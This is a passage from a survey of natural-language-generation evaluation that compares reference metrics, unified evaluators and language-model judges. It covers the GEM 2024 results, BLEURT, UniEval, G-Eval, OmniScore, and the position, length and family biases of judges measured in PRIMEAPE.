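With six systems, swapping two adjacent systems in the ranking lowers the correlation by about 0.06. The judges' rankings therefore differ from the raters' by one or two swaps, and so do those of METEOR, a word-matching metric from 2005, on three of the criteria. These results give no reason to prefer the judges to METEOR for ranking systems.

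BLEU seems to measure style better than content, but the difference comes entirely from one system, RDFpyrealb, which rarely omits anything but writes clumsily. Sedoc and colleagues say one would expect the difference from a metric based on n-grams. However, the raters put the other five systems in the same order on all four criteria, so without RDFpyrealb, BLEU's correlation is 0.70 in every column.

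For single English texts, the correlations between judges and raters were mostly between 0.4 and 0.5. The raters agreed with each other fairly well on omissions and additions (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 and 0.67) but less on grammaticality and fluency (0.47 and 0.43). The judges also gave far higher scores. SaarLST averaged 6.97 out of 7 for grammaticality from the judges and 6.04 from the raters. Scores so close to the maximum make it hard to tell good systems apart.

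When the raters and the judges disagreed, the raters were not necessarily right. RDFpyrealb turns every triple into a statement, so it should omit almost nothing. The judges gave it 6.78 for avoiding omissions, and the raters gave it 5.57. The organisers also included the human-written WebNLG texts in one test set. The raters placed these texts in the bottom group for omissions, even below RDFpyrealb, while the judges placed them in the top group. Sedoc and colleagues think that awkward wording may have lowered the raters' scores for content. They also suggest that raters now compare the older human texts with the fluent output of language models. In either case, a judge that assessed content correctly would correlate less well with the raters.

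### Results for Spanish

For Spanish, OSU CompLing used a version of Llama 2 trained on Spanish texts, while the two DCU systems generated English text and machine-translated it. OSU CompLing had the highest average human scores on all four criteria, although its lead over DCU-NLG-PBN was clear only for omissions (6.07 against 5.87). In English, DCU-NLG-PBN scored well above OSU CompLing. Sedoc and colleagues conclude that training a model for the target language is better than translating. The comparison supports this, but it involves only two teams, whose systems also differ in other ways.

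The judges ranked the three systems in nearly the same order as the raters, which is weak evidence with so few systems. For single texts, the correlations on omissions and additions were higher than in English, mostly 0.5 to 0.7. The Spanish raters also agreed with each other more, with an alpha of 0.84 or more on these two criteria. Sedoc and colleagues say this may be because the raters were skilled bilinguals, but also that the raters may have used language models. If they did, the agreement between raters and judges would be partly circular.

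### Twenty-nine ways to compare a text with its data

Reference texts caused much of the trouble in the 2024 task, and a metric that compares the output directly with the triples would avoid it. *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 such methods. For each method, the researchers correlated the scores of individual texts with human ratings of whether the text correctly represents its triples. Three people had rated each text on a three-point scale.

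They used two sets of 100 texts. The first came from the human evaluation of WebNLG 2017. For the second, they extracted new triples about people and cities from the GREC collection of Wikipedia introductions, had five existing systems describe them and collected new ratings, so no method could have seen these texts in training. They also tried each method on two forms of the input: the original triples, and a version in plain words, with spaces in place of the special characters. The table gives Pearson correlations for some of the methods:

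| Method | 2017 data, triples | 2017 data, plain words | New data, triples | New data, plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three language-model judges, averaged | 0.635 | 0.367 | 0.716 | 0.720 |
| BLEURT | 0.530 | 0.501 | 0.713 | 0.733 |
| SBERT (distance between sentence vectors) | 0.507 | 0.582 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.572 | 0.670 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.309 | 0.329 | 0.246 | 0.387 |
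| BLEU | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.400 | 0.127 |
| Dice (shared words) | 0.290 | 0.321 | −0.021 | 0.074 |

BLEURT had the highest correlation on the new data, at 0.733, although its developers had trained it to compare a text with a human reference. The best single judge, Command R+, was just behind at 0.729. With 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.733 runs from about 0.63 to 0.81, so the data don't establish a winner among the leading methods. They do separate these methods from the word-overlap metrics, which Huidrom and colleagues consider unsuitable for the purpose. A larger edit distance means less similarity, so a working edit-distance metric should correlate negatively. Edit distance scored −0.400 on the new data in plain words, slightly better than ROUGE-1.

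The judges' correlation on the 2017 data fell from 0.635 to 0.367 when the triples were rewritten as plain words. Huidrom and colleagues believe the models had been trained on these data and partly recognised which texts belonged to which triples, and that the rewriting obscured the connection. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results for the new data, where the same rewriting made almost no difference. Validating a language-model judge on old public data can therefore make it look better or worse than it would on new texts.

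Huidrom and colleagues call a correlation of just over 0.7 low, because values above 0.8 are common for tasks that start from text. But it isn't unusually low for single texts. The best evaluator in WMT's 2026 round reached 0.736 on segments, using a somewhat different calculation. The judges behind the 0.7 correlation were also fairly weak models by current standards, including one with only 7 billion parameters.

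Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025) trained a metric for evaluating descriptions of database facts in several languages. The metric, described in *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, scores additions and omissions separately, as the GEM raters did.

### From benchmark to series

Sedoc and colleagues now describe GEM as an initiative that creates datasets and tools and runs evaluations. The programme for the late 2025 conference in Hanoi, included in the *Proceedings of the 18th International Natural Language Generation Conference* (2025), lists the 2024 task as a completed challenge. The same session had an invited talk on ReproNLP and one proposal for a new shared task, on live commentary, but no new GEM round.

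The outputs of the 2024 systems are public, along with half of the ratings. The organisers are holding back the other half for a later release so that language model developers can't train on all the data. The human evaluation of the Swahili texts was still unfinished when the English and Spanish results came out, more than a year and a half after the teams submitted their systems' outputs.

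## Unified metrics and language-model judges

GEM gave developers the same collection of metrics for every task and left them to decide which to trust. Other researchers have tried, with good reason, to build one evaluator for all tasks. Some judgements recur across tasks, such as whether one text supports another. An evaluator that has learned to make such a judgement for one task should be useful for others, and its developers can pool training data from tasks that have too little on their own. Instructions can cover the differences between tasks. Researchers already tell human raters to judge a summary by the article's main points and a reply by the question. If a program can follow the same instructions, developers can evaluate a new kind of text by writing a paragraph of instructions instead of building a new metric.

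### One comparison for three kinds of task

*Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2021) sorts tasks by what happens to the information in the input. Compression tasks, such as summarisation, keep the important information. Transduction tasks, such as translation, keep all of it in a different form. Creation tasks, such as dialogue, add new information.

All their metrics use one measurement, which they call alignment. For each of the *k* tokens in a text *a*, a neural network estimates how likely it is that another text *b* supports it:

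$$\mathrm{align}(a \to b) = \langle \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k \rangle, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

The metrics differ in which texts they compare and how they combine the values. In the table, *x* is the input, *y* the output, *r* a reference text and *c* a background document.

| Kind of task | Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Consistency | mean of align(*y* → *x*) |
| Compression | Relevance | mean of align(*r* → *y*) × mean of align(*y* → *x*) |
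| Transduction | Preservation | harmonic mean of the two means, for *y* → *x* and *x* → *y* |
| Creation | Engagingness | sum of align(*y* → *x* and *c* together) |
| Creation | Groundedness | sum of align(*y* → *c*) |

Suppose a summary reads "The museum in Leeds reopened on Monday" and the article doesn't mention Leeds. If "in" and "Leeds" get 0 and the other five words get 1, consistency is 5/7 = 0.71. If the sentence is instead a reply and the background document does mention Leeds, all seven words count and engagingness is 7. A true addition can therefore lower the score in one task and raise it in another, only because the formula changes with the task.

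On the dialogue dataset PersonaChat, adding the values instead of averaging them raised one version's correlation with human ratings of how interesting a reply was from 0.18 to 0.53. But a sum grows with length, and Deng and colleagues found that reply length alone did far better on PersonaChat than earlier metrics. If a visitor asks when the museum reopens, the off-topic reply "It has 40,000 objects, among them a Roman mosaic" scores about 9 and the useful "On Monday at ten" about 4, assuming the background document fully supports both.

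The scheme is also less unified in practice than in the table, because the tasks share a principle for designing metrics more than a single metric. Deng and colleagues estimated alignment in three ways: comparing word vectors as BERTScore does, training a network to label each token, and training a network to predict the mean or sum directly. Comparing vectors worked best for relevance and preservation but did very badly at judging consistency in one set of news summaries. They also trained separate networks for different datasets.

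### One question for each criterion

UniEval, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) present in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, turns every criterion into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" A network reads the question, the text and whatever else the criterion requires. Its score is

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

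If the network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Zhong and colleagues trained their network without human ratings. Their good examples were human-written texts, and a program damaged these to make bad ones. To make a summary inconsistent, for instance, it changed numbers or names or replaced words with their antonyms. To make one incoherent, it replaced a sentence with one from a similar summary. They had first trained the network on about 185,000 yes-or-no questions from other tasks, such as whether one sentence follows from another.

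The table gives average Spearman correlations with human ratings of single texts. USR is the dialogue metric described earlier, and BARTScore scores a text using the probability that a language model gives it.

| Texts | UniEval | Best earlier evaluator with several scores |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.474 | 0.385 (BARTScore) |
| Dialogue replies | 0.577 | 0.403 (USR) |
| Descriptions of restaurants and hotels | 0.282 | 0.263 (BARTScore) |

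UniEval had one evaluator for summaries and another for dialogue. The third row shows how well the summary evaluator transfers, because Zhong and colleagues applied it to descriptions without further training. Its advantage almost disappeared, and its correlations for informativeness were only 0.23 and 0.25 on the two datasets. For that criterion, the evaluator judged whether the sentence was informative "according to the reference", so a human-written text still determined which facts the reader needs (*N*).

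A question may not measure the criterion it names. Zhong and colleagues also trained versions of UniEval on one criterion at a time. The version for relevance correlated more strongly with ratings of coherence (0.543) than with ratings of relevance (0.463), probably because the damaged training examples for both criteria contain sentences from other summaries.

### Asking a language model for a grade

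A large language model can grade texts without training on damaged ones, because a prompt can describe the criterion. G-Eval, which Yang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a well-known example. Its prompt describes the task and the criterion, and the model writes a list of evaluation steps. The model then grades the text, for instance from 1 to 5, using the prompt with these steps, the source and the text added.

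Whole grades produce many ties, so G-Eval weights each grade *k* by the probability $p(k)$ that the model gives it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \cdot p(k)$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to grades 3, 4 and 5, the score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. For another text, probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 give a score of 4.3. The most likely grade is 4 in both cases, so a judge that reported only this grade would score the two texts the same.

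Leiter, Opitz and colleagues (2023) organised *The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models* to find out how much depends on such choices. Teams could use only six open models and could not train them further, but they could change the prompt, how they obtained a score and how they combined models. The organisers collected new translations and summaries of Wikipedia articles created after 15 July 2023, to keep the test texts out of the models' training data as far as possible. Teams had no reference texts. The table gives Kendall's τ for single texts.

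| Evaluator | English–German | English–Chinese | English–Spanish | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-MI&T Lab | 0.491 | 0.375 | 0.417 | – |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 (outside the rules) | 0.492 | 0.384 | 0.409 | – |
| DSBA | – | – | – | 0.633 |
| LTRC | 0.194 | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.531 |
| Orca Mini, simple prompt (organisers) | 0.073 | 0.188 | 0.065 | 0.560 |
| A second human annotator | 0.458 | 0.480 | 0.239 | 0.625 |

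HIT-MI&T Lab matched GPT-4 using a model with 13 billion parameters. It scored each translation by the probability that the model would generate it, combined over ten prompts with examples, rather than asking the model for a grade. DSBA, which won on summaries, asked for grades on relevance, factuality and readability and gave no examples. The best method depended on the task, even though the permitted models were the same.

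Orca Mini, the smallest model, was nearly useless for translation but did well on summaries with almost the same prompt. That result does not show that it evaluates summaries well, because some of the summaries were bad enough to raise any evaluator's correlation. One of the organisers' summarisers had been trained on patents, and one summary in the data mostly repeated "Wimble is the son of Wimble". On SummEval, which the organisers used for development, the two leading teams reached correlations of only 0.45. The runner-up, iML, had a τ of 0.615 on the test summaries with a prompt that asked only about syntax, although the human score combined content and readability. A judge's scores can therefore correlate with an overall human rating without measuring most of what that rating covers.

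### The same evaluators on different tasks

Before prompted judges became common, *BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) combined human ratings from eleven datasets so that developers could test a metric on many tasks at once. The table gives the metrics' Pearson correlations with correctness ratings for seven datasets. The metrics could use every available reference.

| Texts | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | BERTScore F1 | BLEURT |
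|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Descriptions of database facts | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Image captions | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Answers to open-domain questions | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Answers to questions about images | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Translations | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| News summaries | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

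BLEURT is the best of the four on four datasets and the worst on the news summaries. Scialom and Hill suggest that metrics fail when a task allows many different answers or requires general knowledge. That fits the results for questions about images, but it also implies that translation should be among the easiest tasks, and translation has some of the lowest correlations. Results also vary within a task. BLEURT reached 0.34 and 0.46 on two other collections of summaries, so a single number for "summarisation" would be almost as misleading as one for all tasks.

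*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a comparison of prompted language models with human ratings on 20 evaluation tasks. According to the summary in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), agreement with the human ratings differed substantially between judges, datasets and the properties rated.

NTCIR, a Japanese series of evaluation campaigns, has since run a competition for automatic evaluators that covers several tasks. *Overview of the NTCIR-18 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs (AEOLLM) Task* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four subtasks: dialogue, text expansion, summaries and questions that have no short factual answer. People had scored each text from 1 to 5, and the organisers encouraged evaluators that need no reference text. For every subtask, the organisers measured agreement with the human scores using accuracy, Kendall's τ and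 Spearman's ρ. The second round added long research reports written by language models and received 91 entries from ten teams (Chen, Dong and Li, 2026, *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task*). The competition standardises the rating scale and the measures of agreement but lets teams treat each task differently. *PanguIR Technical Report for NTCIR-18 AEOLLM Task* (2025), for example, describes one team's method, which uses separate instructions for each subtask.

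By contrast, Alam and colleagues' OmniScore models give every text four scores from 1 to 5, for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness, without receiving a label for the task. The models have under a billion parameters and always give the same text the same scores. Alam and colleagues trained them on 539,015 texts graded by GPT-4.1. The test set has 8,617 human-rated texts in six languages. The first two rows below give the average distance from the human rating, so lower is better. The last row is calculated from the average ratings in the paper's tables.

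| Evaluator | Headlines | Paraphrases | Answers | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniScore (mxbai-large) | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 1.09 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| A program that gives every text a 5 | 0.59 | 1.16 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Alam and colleagues conclude that small trained models are more reliable than prompted ones. They are also cheaper, at $0.03 per thousand texts against $0.35. However, the human ratings average 4.33, so a program that gave every text a high score would have lower error than both evaluators on four of the five tasks. (The paper's text gives lower averages than its tables. Using the averages in the text, the program's overall error would be about 0.88, between OmniScore's 0.78 and the better Gemini model's 0.92.) When most texts get high marks, an error measure can't establish that an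 evaluator separates good texts from bad ones. Correlations would be more informative.

OmniScore's large error on summaries probably comes from its teacher model, GPT-4.1, which gave the training summaries an average of 1.62 for informativeness, while people gave the test summaries 4.24. The texts were different but came from the same collection of BBC articles. For translations, GPT-4.1 averaged 4.56 and people averaged 4.36. Presumably GPT-4.1 and the raters disagreed about how much of an article a summary should cover, so a common definition of informativeness did not settle what belongs in *N*.

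### Position, length and family resemblance

Critics of language-model judges have documented preferences unrelated to quality. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured several of these preferences in twelve judges. They collected 2,205 pairs of responses to questions, requests and summarisation tasks in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator and each judge chose the better response or declared a tie on each of five criteria.

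The table gives macro-F1 in per cent. This is the average of the F1 scores for the three possible verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The last column is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places.

| Judge | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall quality | Same after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 40.2 | 53.2 | 46.1 | 49.1 | 86.8 |
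| GPT-5 | 51.7 | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 83.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.1 | 36.7 | 43.8 | 40.4 | 47.7 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0 | 34.5 | 28.8 | 18.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 24.2 | 21.1 | 19.3 | 15.8 | 26.9 | 41.9 |
| Always the most common verdict | 23.0 | 26.8 | 29.4 | 39.4 | 22.9 | – |

Stronger models largely no longer favour a response because of its position. When each pair was judged in both orders, Qwen2.5-7B chose whichever response came first both times in 45.7% of comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2.2%. GPT-5 slightly prefers the second position. Users can also control for position by running each comparison in both orders and discarding verdicts that change, which doubles the number of model calls. Strong judges also follow the required format. All of Gemini's verdicts were usable, compared with 63% of Phi-4-mini's.

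Length is harder to assess because people also tend to prefer longer responses. They chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, and the judges chose it in 64.9%. For overall quality, the gap was close to zero when the responses were similar in length but reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. Longer responses may also contain more, so the data can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

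Larger judges still favour responses from related models. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with both the annotators and unrelated judges, and found that in nine of twelve combinations the judge favoured responses from its own family by 5 to 11 points. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for responses by GPT-4. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses and marked down GPT-4's, and Llama 3.3 slightly disfavoured its own. The effect was weakest for safety and strongest for overall quality and naturalness. Developers can avoid some of this bias by choosing a judge from a different family than the model being evaluated.

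Using several judges has limited benefit because they make the same mistakes. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with people (a kappa of 0.46 against 0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one, usually a tie. A majority vote of the five scored 48.9, slightly below Gemini alone. Another proposed remedy is a "meta-judge", a language model that checks other judges' verdicts. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this work and finds it promising, but one study it reviews found only modest improvements in position bias.

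A language-model judge's explanation can help a developer see why it chose a response, but a coherent explanation doesn't show that the choice was correct. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to read only the judge's explanation and work out which response it favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, 87% of the explanations supported that verdict and 2% supported the correct one.

### Prompts, versions and single criteria

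The ranking of judges also depends on the wording of the prompt. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions, and the same judge came first with all three in only four of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. Averages over all criteria varied less, so the changes are mostly among judges that perform similarly. G-Eval's weighting doesn't address this, because the probabilities it uses also depend on the prompt.

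A change of model version can have a similar effect. Llama 3.1 and 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, agreed with each other more than other related judges did, but their kappa was only 0.64. If a company replaces the model behind its service, scores from before and after may not be comparable. Researchers can avoid this by using an open-weight model whose files they keep, or a small trained metric such as OmniScore. They then miss the improvements in newer models, or have to rescore all the old outputs if they switch. For a judge, a signature like SacreBLEU's would have to include the full prompt and the exact model.

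Judges still agree least with human annotators on single criteria. Gemini's macro-F1 was 58.5 for relevance but only 40.2 for naturalness, and in French no judge did as well on naturalness as a program that always gave the most common verdict. The human ratings may be part of the problem. Annotators declared a tie on naturalness in 95.1% of the French comparisons but only 2.5% of the Hindi ones. Response quality is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the French and Hindi annotators probably applied the criterion differently, and no judge with one set of instructions could match both groups. Mikhailov and colleagues had only one annotator per comparison, with a later review, so they couldn't measure how closely two annotators would agree.

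All twelve judges date from 2024 and 2025. The 2026 WMT results showed that newer models agree much better with raters on single translations. Better models should further reduce misreadings and formatting errors, but they can't alone establish what raters mean by "natural". A judge that shares its training data with the systems under test may also continue to share their blind spots.

### One metric or many

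The same language model can grade a summary, a translation and a reply, but each prompt names a different criterion and provides different material for comparison. Whether this counts as one metric depends on the purpose. For a developer, it is one program to install and run, and adding a task takes a few hours of prompt writing instead of a training set. To a first approximation, researchers also need to investigate its general weaknesses, such as a preference for long texts, only once.

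A language-model judge needs to be validated separately for each task. Orca Mini's results and the spread in JUDGE-BENCH show that good agreement with raters on summaries is not a reason to expect good agreement on translations. Scores also cannot be compared across tasks. The judge is asked different questions about a summary and a reply, so a 4.1 for each may not indicate the same level of quality. A judge's agreement figure is specific to the prompt as well as to the texts and raters, which is consistent with the title of *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026).

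Like language-model judges, human raters need different instructions for each task, and their scores aren't comparable across tasks. This is a fair argument against demanding a single universal scale. But researchers check human raters by having several people rate the same texts, while many papers still use language-model judges without checking them against people. OmniScore comes closer to being a single metric, since it isn't told which task it is scoring. Its results on summaries suggest that this is a drawback when the tasks need different facts.

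### When the output is better than the reference

Judges have also spread because references are losing their value. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, argues that comparing a generated text with a human-written one makes no sense if the generated text may be better. A similarity metric would lower the text's score for every improvement. Raters in the 2024 GEM task gave WebNLG's human-written texts low marks, which supports his argument. The argument applies less to references that serve as a list of facts. A program that writes more clearly than a journalist may still have to include the journalist's main points.

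Reiter also expects readability to matter less in evaluation, because language models almost always write fluently. Evaluators would still need to assess accuracy, omissions and whether a text suits its context. He thinks language-model judges do this well in some cases but not others, and criticises researchers who don't check whether their judges work. For human evaluation, he prefers knowledgeable people who mark specific problems, as in the basketball task, to crowd workers who give ratings and may have a language model do the work.

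Reiter wants researchers to look beyond test sets and measure what a system changes in the world. He cites a 2026 study of health advice by Bean and colleagues. Language models did well when they were given a description of the medical scenario directly, and when another language model played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often described their problems in a confused way. A judge that read only the final answers could not have found this. Cost is still the main obstacle to such studies, as it was in 2006, and Reiter accepts that most evaluations will remain simpler.

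Safety needs a different kind of measurement, because an average can hide rare failures. Reiter's example is a medical system that gives good answers in 99.9% of cases and harmful ones in 0.1%, which he considers unacceptable. To have a 95% chance of seeing one such failure, a researcher would need about 3,000 answers. A language-model judge could screen them all and pass the suspicious ones to an expert. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the good answers, the expert would have to review about 60 false alarms for every three real failures, which is manageable. But someone would still have to read a sample of the answers the judge approved to estimate how many failures it had missed.
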